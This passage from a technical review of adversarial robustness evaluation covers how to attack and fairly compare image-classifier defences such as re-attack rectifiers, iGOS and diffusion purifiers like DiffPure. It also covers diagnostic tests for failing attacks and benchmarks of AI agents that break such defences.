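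$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min\big(Z(x+\delta)_a,\ Z(x+\delta)_b\big)-Z(x+\delta)_y .$$

If the result is positive, both wrong classes score higher than the true one. When the re-attack lowers the leading class's score, the runner-up, which is also wrong, will often become the prediction. The attacker can check each candidate image by running the re-attack on it, and try another pair if the image fails. With ten classes, there are only 36 pairs of wrong classes. This could work even if the detector never made a mistake.

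When the re-attack comes after a real detector, an attacker may have an even simpler way to fool the system, without having to fool the classifier. The detector in Experiment 3, from *Attack as Defense*, flags images whose label changes after unusually few attack steps. Suppose the attacker moves a clean image almost to the decision boundary, but not across it. The classifier still labels the image correctly, but the detector should flag it because very few steps would change the label. The re-attack then pushes the image across the boundary and replaces the correct label with a wrong one. The attacker's perturbation is slightly smaller than an ordinary adversarial one.

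The detector caught 99.6% of CW images, which lie just beyond the boundary. If it flags images just short of the boundary at a similar rate, the attack would defeat the system on nearly all of them. Morimoto and colleagues tried neither of these attacks, so this is only a prediction, but it would be easy to test.

Tramèr and colleagues have already attacked a defence that relies on distance to the decision boundary. This detector rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. The attackers made a confidently misclassified image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with no detections. An attacker can therefore choose how far an image lies from the boundary rather than accept the distance that standard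 attacks produce.

A fair comparison would need an equally determined attack on iGOS. An attacker could recompute its mask at every step but treat the mask as constant when calculating the gradient. Blurring is linear, so the rest of the gradient would be exact. If the mask changed a lot between steps, this approximation might be poor, and the attacker would have to try another method before concluding that iGOS was robust. EOT is the natural starting point for attacking the noise vote.

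### What a static test can support

Static tests are still useful because some attackers don't know about the defence. They may, for instance, have taken adversarial images from a public collection or attacked a model before its owner added protection. Both defences should then face the same file of images, because the attacker's choices don't depend on which defence is in place. A paper that relies on this threat model should explain why attackers wouldn't learn about the defence. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit images to the system.

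A static test is also a sensible first experiment. It takes little compute compared with an attack through a purifier that takes 518 times as long to run as the classifier. Since an informed attacker can always use the static images, accuracy on them is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a defence that fails this test needs no further attack. Tramèr and colleagues want papers to report such results in an appendix as a sanity check and base the main evaluation on adaptive attacks.

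Morimoto and colleagues tested whether re-attacking is feasible, and static tests suit that purpose. For untargeted attacks on images, their results support the claim that if a detector has correctly flagged an image, and the attacker did not plan for the re-attack, the FGSM version recovers the original label at least 91% of the time on the classifiers tested. To claim that it does better than iGOS under these conditions, they would have to run both methods on the same set of static images. To claim that it is more robust, they would need a separate attack on each method.

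## Comparing randomised and diffusion-based purifiers

Attacking each method separately is hardest when one of them is a diffusion-based purifier, because these purifiers run a large network many times for every image and most draw fresh random numbers each time. Published scores for DiffPure, the best-known one, range from 42% to 81% on CIFAR-10 at the same $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, mostly because the attacks differ.

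### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, usually at 1,000 noise levels. DiffPure uses such a model in three stages:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming image $x$, which may be adversarial, to bring it to noise level $t$:
$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$
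2. Go back to level 0 in small steps. At each step the network's prediction gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0 = \big(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and the purifier moves part of the way towards it.
3. Classify the result.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to level 100. With the usual noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 41 brightness levels, while the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation but leave enough of the picture for the network to restore.

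The choice of noise level matters for any comparison. In *ADBM*, raising it from 100 to 150 increased the robust accuracy of a fast version of DiffPure from 42.2% to 49.0% and cut its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. A new purifier with a tuned noise level could beat DiffPure at level 100 by several points because of the tuning alone.

The second stage can also vary. The DDPM sampler adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step, while the DDIM sampler gets all its randomness from the first stage and can skip most of the steps with little loss of accuracy.

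### Getting a gradient through the purifier

To compute an exact gradient, the attacker has to keep the intermediate results of every denoising step in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes, while DiffPure uses 100 steps. Researchers have tried four ways to avoid this memory limit.

BPDA treats the purifier as the identity, which is a better approximation for a light filter or mild compression than for diffusion. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that attacked images were at an average $L_2$ distance of 1.08 from the clean image before purification with DDPM and 3.64 afterwards. Lee and Kim measured 81.5% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA.

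The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient. The method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. When PGD with EOT used this gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4%.

A surrogate attack computes the gradient through a chain that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. With 20 steps instead of DiffPure's 100, accuracy fell to 46.8%. Surrogates with even fewer steps were weaker, leaving accuracy at 50.1% with ten steps and 62.9% with four.

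Gradient checkpointing gives the full gradient. It stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed, which saves memory but takes more computation.

Lee and Kim also tested a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten denoising steps, few enough to compute the full gradient. Accuracy under attack was 70.5% with the adjoint method, 36.0% with the full gradient and 36.4% with a four-step surrogate. This version has no random denoising steps, so the adjoint method was the weak part of the attack. On the random version, the four-step surrogate was 16 points worse than the 20-step one, so an evaluator should check a surrogate on each purifier separately.

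### What the attack costs

An attack with $S$ steps and $K$ EOT samples per step runs the purifier forwards and backwards $S \times K$ times for each image. Lee and Kim use $S = 200$ and $K = 20$, as does *ADBM*, which gives 4,000 runs per image. At 100 denoising steps per run, the attack calls the diffusion network 400,000 times per image, or about 205 million times for 512 images. Checkpointing adds calls because it repeats part of the forward computation.

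According to *ADBM*, one run of the original 100-step purifier takes 4.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card processing one image at a time. At that speed, the forward passes alone would take almost five hours per image. Batching greatly shortens this, but Lee and Kim still needed almost ten days on one data-centre card for an experiment with only 30 calls per run.

There is an obvious temptation to use fewer steps and samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, and *ADBM* supply enough results to see what that does to DiffPure's score:

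| Study | Attack steps | EOT samples | Purifier runs per image | DiffPure accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 1 | 20 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 200 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 48.93% |
| *ADBM* | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 45.83% |
| *ADBM* | 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 45.64% |
| *ADBM* | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 46.16% |

Accuracy falls by 20 points between 20 and 4,000 runs. Doubling either the samples or the steps after that changes accuracy by less than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which is more than one point. This is good evidence that PGD can't lower DiffPure's accuracy much further, though another kind of attack might.

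### DiffPure under changing protocols

The best-known DiffPure scores below are all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the classifier, sampler and number of images vary. Their apparent steady decline may therefore not be due to better attacks alone.

| Accuracy | Source of the score | Classifier | Attack and gradient | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.29% | DiffPure's inventors | Apparently WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack, adjoint | 512 |
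| 51.13% | Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | PGD with EOT, surrogate | 512 |
| 46.84% | Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT, surrogate | 512 |
| 45.83% | *ADBM* | Probably WRN-70-16 | PGD with EOT, full gradient | 512 |
| 42.2% | *ADBM*, five-step DDIM version | WRN-70-16 | PGD with EOT, full gradient | 512 |
| 48.93% | Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 1,024 |

The fall from 71.29% to 51.13% is far too large to be sampling error, and it comes from changing both the attack and the gradient. On WRN-28-10, Lee and Kim got 74.4% from PGD with the adjoint gradient, 63.6% from AutoAttack with the surrogate, and 46.8% from PGD with the surrogate. Improving only the attack or only the gradient would have left most of the overestimate.

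The further fall to 45.83% is less certain. The two studies used the same numbers of steps and samples, so their attacks differ mainly in the use of the full gradient. But if each study drew its own 512 images, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the 5.3-point fall. The choice of classifier can matter almost as much, since DiffPure scored 4.3 points lower on the smaller network under Lee and Kim's protocol.

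The last drop, to 42.2%, comes from a change to the purifier, not a stronger attack. *ADBM* replaced the 100 random denoising steps with five deterministic ones, which makes the purifier much faster and slightly less robust. A table that lists 42.2% as a BPDA result has the wrong attack, since *ADBM* reports 81.4% for DiffPure under BPDA. Dou and colleagues' *AMRM-Pure* comparison also lists 42.2% for DiffPure, so a method that beats that figure has beaten the faster five-step version.

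### Rankings that depend on the attack

Randomness in the purifier can probably mislead AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size. In *ADBM*, AutoAttack left the fast DiffPure at 62.7% when plain PGD left 42.2%, even though both used the full gradient and 20 EOT samples. Adversarially trained networks show the opposite pattern. These are Lee and Kim's results on WRN-28-10, in per cent:

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
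|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 66.01 | 63.38 | 63.38 |
| DiffPure | 46.84 | 63.60 | 46.84 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82 | 70.47 | 55.82 |

Lee and Kim's purifier leads adversarial training by 7 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 10 under PGD, so the last column is the one to compare.

A weak gradient can also hide differences between purifiers. GDMP, a diffusion purifier from 2022, nudges the image back towards the input during denoising to preserve its content. The nudge can use squared error (MSE) or a measure of structural similarity (SSIM). Two studies tested it with and without this guidance on CIFAR-10:

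| GDMP version | BPDA, Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 75.23 | 38.44 | 40.82 |
| MSE | 75.59 | 24.06 | 40.97 |
| SSIM | 74.02 | 6.88 | 38.18 |

Under BPDA, the three versions score within two points of each other. With the surrogate gradient, guidance greatly reduces robustness, which makes sense because it pulls the image towards an input that contains the perturbation. Liu and colleagues found almost no reduction, but they used 20 steps and 10 samples, while Lee and Kim used 200 steps and 20 samples. *ADBM* reports 22.1% for guided GDMP with the larger settings and a full gradient, close to Lee and Kim's MSE result. The higher scores are therefore probably overestimates, and anyone using GDMP as a baseline should not take them from that table.

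### Which gains exceed sampling error

Several newer purifiers reportedly beat DiffPure by 2 to 9 points. *ADBM* fine-tunes the diffusion model into a bridge model that goes directly from a noisy attacked image to the clean one. Liu and colleagues' method, ADDT, also fine-tunes on attacked images. Lee and Kim's purifier needs no training; it adds and removes noise eight times, starting with small amounts.

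We calculated the margins below from the published accuracies under PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples, treating the two scores in each row as independent.

| New method | Classifier and budget | New score | DiffPure | Gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim's purifier | WRN-28-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 55.82 | 46.84 | 9.0 | ±6.1 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | WRN-70-16, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.88 | 51.13 | 5.8 | ±6.1 |
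| ADDT | WRN-28-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 55.76 | 48.93 | 6.8 | ±4.3 |
| Bridge model | WRN-70-16, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 47.7 | 42.2 | 5.5 | ±6.1 |
| Bridge model | WRN-70-16, $L_2$ 1 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 2.5 | ±5.9 |

Two of the five gains clearly exceed the margin. The other three might pass a paired test, since each study presumably used the same images for both methods. The bridge model's gain of 5.5 points, or 28 images out of 512, would pass the plain McNemar test if the two purifiers' results differed on fewer than about 204 images, which is quite plausible. Its 2.5-point gain under $L_2$ would pass only if they differed on fewer than about 43, which is unlikely when both purifiers are random.

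ADDT's gain is also similar under both attacks. It was 6.2 points under the weaker attack with 200 purifier runs and 6.8 under the stronger one, although both methods' scores fell by about 7 points. On ImageNet, however, the gain shrank to half a point under the stronger attack, well within sampling error.

Lee and Kim's 9-point gain could come partly from an easier test, which no sampling margin accounts for. Their purifier takes 470 denoising steps in each of ten runs, and the most successful surrogate used only seven. DiffPure takes 100 steps, and its surrogate used 20. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates against their purifier, including one with 20 steps, and reported the lowest accuracy. But a coarse surrogate had overstated DiffPure's robustness by 16 points, and the same could have happened here.

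### Purifiers from 2026 that share a classifier

Three papers from 2026 test purifiers with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but their scores do not belong in one ranking:

- *NADD*, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 and reports AutoAttack and PGD with EOT.
- *AMRM-Pure* uses an $L_2$ budget of 1, alongside its $L_\infty$ tests, and PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples.
- Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, test a deterministic purifier under one attack and take their rivals' scores from a paper that used another.

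DiffPure shows how much the attack budget can matter. Under PGD with EOT, it scored 79.5% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 in Lee and Kim's tests and 60.8% at a budget of 1 in *ADBM*. The sampler and the classifier also changed, but doubling the budget probably explains most of the 19-point drop. A new purifier that scored 65% would have beaten DiffPure at a budget of 1 but not at 0.5.

*AMRM-Pure*'s best variant leads the fast DiffPure by about 20 points under $L_\infty$, far more than sampling error could explain.

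PurSAMERE works quite differently from DiffPure. It looks near the input $x_{\text{in}}$ for an image that a denoising network reconstructs well after someone adds noise to it:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{\|x - x_{\text{in}}\|_2 \le \rho}\ \max_{\|e\|_2 \le r}\ R(x + e),$$

where $R$ is the average reconstruction error, $\rho$ limits how far the purifier may move the image, and the inner maximisation steers it away from narrow dips in $R$ that may only be errors of the network. Hoang and colleagues fix the noise samples in advance, so the same input always gives the same output and an attacker needs no EOT.

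That reduces the computation each attack step needs, but the attacker still has to differentiate through an optimisation loop. Hoang and colleagues argue that an attack with full knowledge of the fixed noise gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy, but this holds only if the attack finds nearly every weakness.

### Should the attacker know the random numbers?

A comparison between a deterministic purifier and a random one depends on what the attacker knows about the random draws. Under the usual rule, the attacker knows their distribution but must choose a perturbation before the defence makes them. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the actual draws, for instance from a leaked random seed. Purifiers with the DDPM sampler kept much of their robustness when the attacker knew only the noise from the first stage, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. Purifiers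 with the DDIM sampler lost most of their robustness even when the attacker knew only the first-stage noise.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports a similar test, in which a DDPM purifier scored 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT when the random draws could vary, but 23.7% when the attack and the final test used the same draws. The paper treats 23.7% as the genuine robustness and attributes the rest to misleading gradients. It argues that EOT is a transfer attack, because it attacks the average of many purifiers while the test uses only one of them. Consistent with this, the EOT perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with those made for the actual draws.

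However, some of that difference would remain even with perfect gradients. Write $\xi$ for the random draws and $c(\delta,\xi)$ for 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each image,

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_\delta c(\delta,\xi)\Big] \ \le\ \min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[c(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

The left side is the accuracy against an attacker who sees the draws first, and the right side is the accuracy against one who does not. Suppose a purifier has two equally likely draws, and that one perturbation fools it only on the first and another only on the second. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, but one who has to guess succeeds only half the time, so the randomness gives real protection as long as the draws stay secret.

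It is unclear how much of the measured gap is real in this sense. The levelling off in *ADBM* suggests that extra EOT samples would not close the gap, but that test used a different diffusion model, and a better attack might still exist.

Secrecy also protects less if the attacker can try again. If the system classifies a given attacked image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. When one success is enough for the attacker, accuracy on a single draw overstates the safety of a random defence.

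A fair table therefore needs results both for an attacker who knows the random draws and for one who does not. A deterministic purifier with 35% robust accuracy would beat that DDPM purifier if the attacker knew the draws, but would lose to it by 24 points under EOT if the attacker did not. Reporting the deterministic method under the usual rule and the random one with known draws would bias the comparison toward the deterministic method.

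### A protocol with fixed compute

The following steps give both purifiers an attack of the same size and show whether it was large enough:

1. Fix the classifier's weights, the norm and the budget, and use the same 1,000 or more images for both purifiers. Choose each purifier's noise level and number of denoising steps beforehand, and treat a faster version as a separate method.

2. Compute full gradients with checkpointing. If that is impossible, build a shorter version of the purifier for which it is possible, and check that the surrogate attack does about as well as the full gradient there. Then try surrogates of several lengths on the complete purifier.

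3. Count purifier runs per image and give both methods the same number. For a deterministic purifier, EOT samples are useless, so spend the 4,000 runs on more attack steps and restarts.

4. Increase the attack in stages, for example 200, 1,000 and 4,000 runs, and plot accuracy at each stage for both methods. For a random purifier, then double the steps and the samples separately, as *ADBM* does. For a deterministic one, double the steps and the restarts. If either method's accuracy is still falling, continue with both.

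5. Decide in advance what counts as level. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two runs varies by 1.4, and a 1-point drop means little. With five runs at each stage, the 95% margin for the difference is about 1.2 points.

6. Test the final perturbations on fresh random draws, at least ten per image, and report the average accuracy. When combining several attacks, use one set of draws to choose the most damaging perturbation for each image and another set to score it. Otherwise luck counts as a successful attack: an image that is right 90% of the time would survive three equally ineffective attacks only 73% of the time.

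7. Repeat the attack with known draws and report that accuracy in its own column.

At 4,000 runs per image, the full test may be practical only for purifiers with few denoising steps. For a slower purifier, an evaluator can run all the stages on a random 100 of the images and the largest attack that compute allows on the rest. If accuracy on those 100 images keeps falling under attacks larger than the one used on the rest, the score for the full set is too high, and a small lead over another purifier is not good evidence of greater robustness.

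## Checking the evaluation and reporting it

Doubling an attack's steps shows whether it stopped too early, but even a very long attack can follow a useless gradient or contain a bug. Either fault can make a weak defence score as well as a robust one. Evaluators can catch many such failures with tests that take far less work than inventing a better attack.

### Tests that every attack should pass

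Most of these tests come from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues.

| Test | Result with a working attack | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Accuracy falls to 0% | A bug or a useless gradient |
| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy never rises | Settings that don't suit the larger budgets |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy stays level | Too few steps |
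| Compare an iterative attack with FGSM | The iterative attack leaves lower accuracy | A bad step size or a bug |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | The white-box attack does at least as well on nearly every image | A defence that hides its gradient |
| Try 10,000 or more random perturbations per image | They find nothing that the attack missed | An attack that needs improving |
| Fix the random draws of a randomised defence | The attack succeeds | A fault unrelated to the randomness |

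With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a cat with a photograph of a dog, so adversarial examples must exist. Even a limit of 0.5 per pixel value lets the attacker turn every image the same grey. A deterministic classifier then gives every image the same label, which is right for one CIFAR-10 image in ten. Any accuracy above 10% at that limit therefore means that the attack failed.

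On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9. In the targeted FGSM attacks by Morimoto and colleagues, perturbations towards the second most likely label had an average length of 4.1, and the re-attack recovered 99% of those images. For the third to fifth most likely labels, the average length was between 10.1 and 12.6, and the re-attack recovered between 16% and 30%. Changes that large can turn one digit into another, so the low rates are poor evidence of a weakness in the re-attack.

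The number of steps an attack needs varies a lot. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps when each step changes a pixel by one brightness level, but they cite a case that needed a million. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries.

They also suggest removing a defence's protective parts and attacking what remains. Defences often come with other changes, such as a different network architecture. If the stripped version still looks robust, one of those changes is probably interfering with the attack.

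Defences that run extra computation at test time need further checks, and Croce and colleagues extended the 2019 guide to cover them. In their re-tests, they sometimes fixed the random seed to see whether a defence's apparent strength came from its optimisation or its randomness. For defences that process images in batches, they distinguish an attacker who controls one image from one who controls the whole batch.

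These tests can't prove that an attack is good enough. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could pass every item on their list. Most of the tests don't apply to the January 2026 comparison, because none of its attacks targets a complete defence.

### Six indicators of a failing attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents indicators for finding faults in the attack itself. Each indicator gives a yes-or-no result for one image and points to a fix.

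| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny changes to the image move the loss a lot | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | More steps or a larger step size |
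| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | A different loss |

Two of these need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the test draws 100 points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 from the image and computes

$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\ 1\Big),$$

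where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at each sampled point. The indicator triggers at 0.1. For incomplete optimisation, write $\hat L^{(i)}$ for the lowest loss that the attack has reached by step $i$ of $n$ (this attack minimises its loss). The indicator triggers if the last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement:

$$D(x) = \frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}} \ge 0.01 .$$

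The first two indicators run on ten images before the attack starts, since a useless gradient would waste the whole run. The next three run on every image after the attack. If the attack still fails and no indicator has triggered, the unconstrained test runs on ten images.

Silent success affected the PGD code in four popular libraries, including Foolbox, which Morimoto and colleagues used. It probably did little harm to their results, because they kept only images on which the attack had succeeded.

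Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The two middle columns use APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with DLR loss, which uses ratios of differences between raw class scores.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Indicators under the original attack |
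|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | Unavailable gradient, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
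| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

Neither of the two APGD losses, cross-entropy and DLR, is reliably better than the other. DLR breaks distillation, which cross-entropy completely fails to break, but leaves the detector in the fifth row at 68%. The two controls, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators.

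Some of these results come from MNIST tests with a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any digit grey. A high score at that budget proves that the original attack failed, but the low score after the attack was fixed is little evidence about robustness at the usual budget of 0.3.

The indicators also flagged six well-regarded robust classifiers, five of them from *RobustBench*. Unconstrained APGD failed on two to ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because they didn't present a repaired attack that lowered any of the six scores, and an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within the 8/255 limit.

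For a rectifier, the transfer indicator triggers whenever rectification succeeds, because both mean that an image fools the base classifier but not the complete defence. The re-attack's 99.0% on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 is therefore also a 99.0% transfer failure. Readers can't tell from that number alone whether the rectifier is strong or the attack didn't take it into account.

### Planting an adversarial example

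Carlini and colleagues had advised researchers to try new attacks on deliberately weakened models. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a test that uses the defence itself. For each clean image, it works like this:

1. Sample many points close to the image, within a fraction of the budget, and at least one point at exactly the budget's distance.
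2. Run them all through the defended network without its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points and one for the outer points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image. Rescale the new layer so that its raw scores cover about the same range as before, since unusual ranges can defeat some attacks.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network. Every outer point is an adversarial example within the budget, so the attack has something to find.
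5. Record how often it succeeds, and give random sampling about the same number of tries.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Defences that use a detector need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted points must go undetected. In the second, the attack must trigger the detector, which exposes attacks that don't account for the detector.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test, and nobody had broken two of those eleven defences before. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack on it found the planted example only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had left batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, in a mode that changed the network during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. Their attack got a perfect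 test score and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack on it scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test, while a new attack scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations still passed the planted test. In one, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack pushed each image away from the label the classifier gave it instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected images that the classifier had got wrong. (The re-attack does this on purpose.) The planted test can't catch this bug because the modified network always starts with the right label.

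Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. An evaluator could make the test easy enough for a weak attack to pass, so the report should include the success rate of random sampling alongside the test score. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks did with scores below 0.95, so failure does not prove that the defence works.

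The test needs a change before it can check an attack on the re-attack. With only two classes, the re-attack would correct every planted example that reached it, because the only other label is the right one. The modified network would have no guaranteed weakness to find. An evaluator could train a last layer with three classes and keep only planted points that the complete system gets wrong. For iGOS, two classes might be enough if the planted points still get the wrong label after blurring.

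### Can AI agents supply the attack?

Independent attacks are scarce because they take expert time. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still blame weak evaluations for slow progress on small perturbations. An AI agent that could break defences on its own would help, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this ability. The agent gets a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these versions is less than half its clean accuracy.

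The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that had been rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report newer scores in the conference version of the paper.

| Attacker | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
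| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Published scores seem to cover models only up to 2025. The latest model in the public attack logs from *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents may do much better. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had invented attack algorithms that beat existing ones, although the targets were language models and the agents started with more than 30 earlier methods.

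Much of the difficulty was getting the code to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to classify images in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, and completed a working iterative attack on 11. Researchers testing their own defence could give the agent a working, differentiable version and skip the first two stages. But the agents never correctly repaired an attack when the gradients were misleading, which is often the hard part of an adaptive attack.

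A successful break is easy to trust, since anyone can run the images through the defence and count the errors, but a failed attempt is very little evidence that the defence is robust. The success criterion is also too coarse for comparing defences. If a defence with 90% clean accuracy fell from a claimed 60% to 46% under attack, it would count as unbroken, even though it could have lost its whole lead over a rival.

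Agents could make it easier to attack two defences with equal effort. In the *AutoAdvExBench* tests, agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so running the same one many times on both methods is affordable. But no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. An older baseline could look more robust only because the agent couldn't handle its code, so both defences should run in the same modern framework before the agent attacks them.

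### A results table that readers can audit

Readers can judge a comparison only if the paper shows how each score was produced. The table below covers one entry from the January 2026 comparison, FGSM under $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. A dash marks information that still needs to be filled in.

| Item | iGOS, without JPEG | Re-attack with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the result | Quoted from Kao and colleagues | Run by Morimoto and colleagues |
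| Classifier | "Simple CNN", 2022 weights | Rebuilt from the 2022 description |
| Checkpoint hash | — | — |
| Classifier's clean accuracy | 82.6% | — |
| Clean accuracy with the defence | — | — |
| Undefended accuracy under attack, all images | — | — |
| Attack settings | — | Foolbox, smallest step that changes the label |
| Labels recovered, static attack | 58.1% | 99.0% |
| Number of images | 43 (inferred) | 1,000 (as in Experiment 1a) |
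| 95% interval | 43% to 72% | 98.2% to 99.5% |
| Accuracy under adaptive attack | — | — |
| Tuning trials | — | 5 values of $\varepsilon$ reported |
| Attack compute | — | — |
| Inference cost per image | — | One gradient and up to 1,000 classifications, going by the pseudocode |
| Result for each image | — | — |

The recovery rates are the only measured results in both columns. A complete table would also have columns for the undefended classifier and the noise vote.

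Some of the blanks would take minutes to fill, because the checkpoint hash, the clean accuracy and a file of per-image results need no new attack. The undefended classifier's accuracy under attack takes only a little more work, because Foolbox searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. Sorting these perturbations by size gives the accuracy at every budget, provided that the file also includes images on which the attack failed or the classifier was already wrong.

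The settings for iGOS can only come from Kao and colleagues or from a re-implementation. The row for adaptive attacks needs the most work.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table with a few different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defence, to a longer one covering a dozen attacks. If later work has lowered an earlier defence's score, they want papers to quote the lower figure, because the original result is wrong.

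### Matching the claim to the evidence

These claims about a rectifier need increasingly strong evidence. The last column shows how far the January 2026 paper supports each one.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the re-attack have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It recovers labels after standard attacks | Static attacks with stated settings, and the number of images | Yes, for images that a detector has correctly flagged |
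| It improves a complete system | A real detector, and accuracy on clean and attacked images with and without the defence | Partly, and only if attacks are common enough |
| It recovers more labels than iGOS | The same weights and attacked images, similar tuning and a paired test | No |
| It makes the classifier more robust | An adaptive attack that passes the diagnostic tests, next to the undefended score | No |
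| It is more robust than iGOS | Such an attack on each method under one threat model, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero | No |

The third claim has better support if the noise vote replaces iGOS, because Morimoto and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

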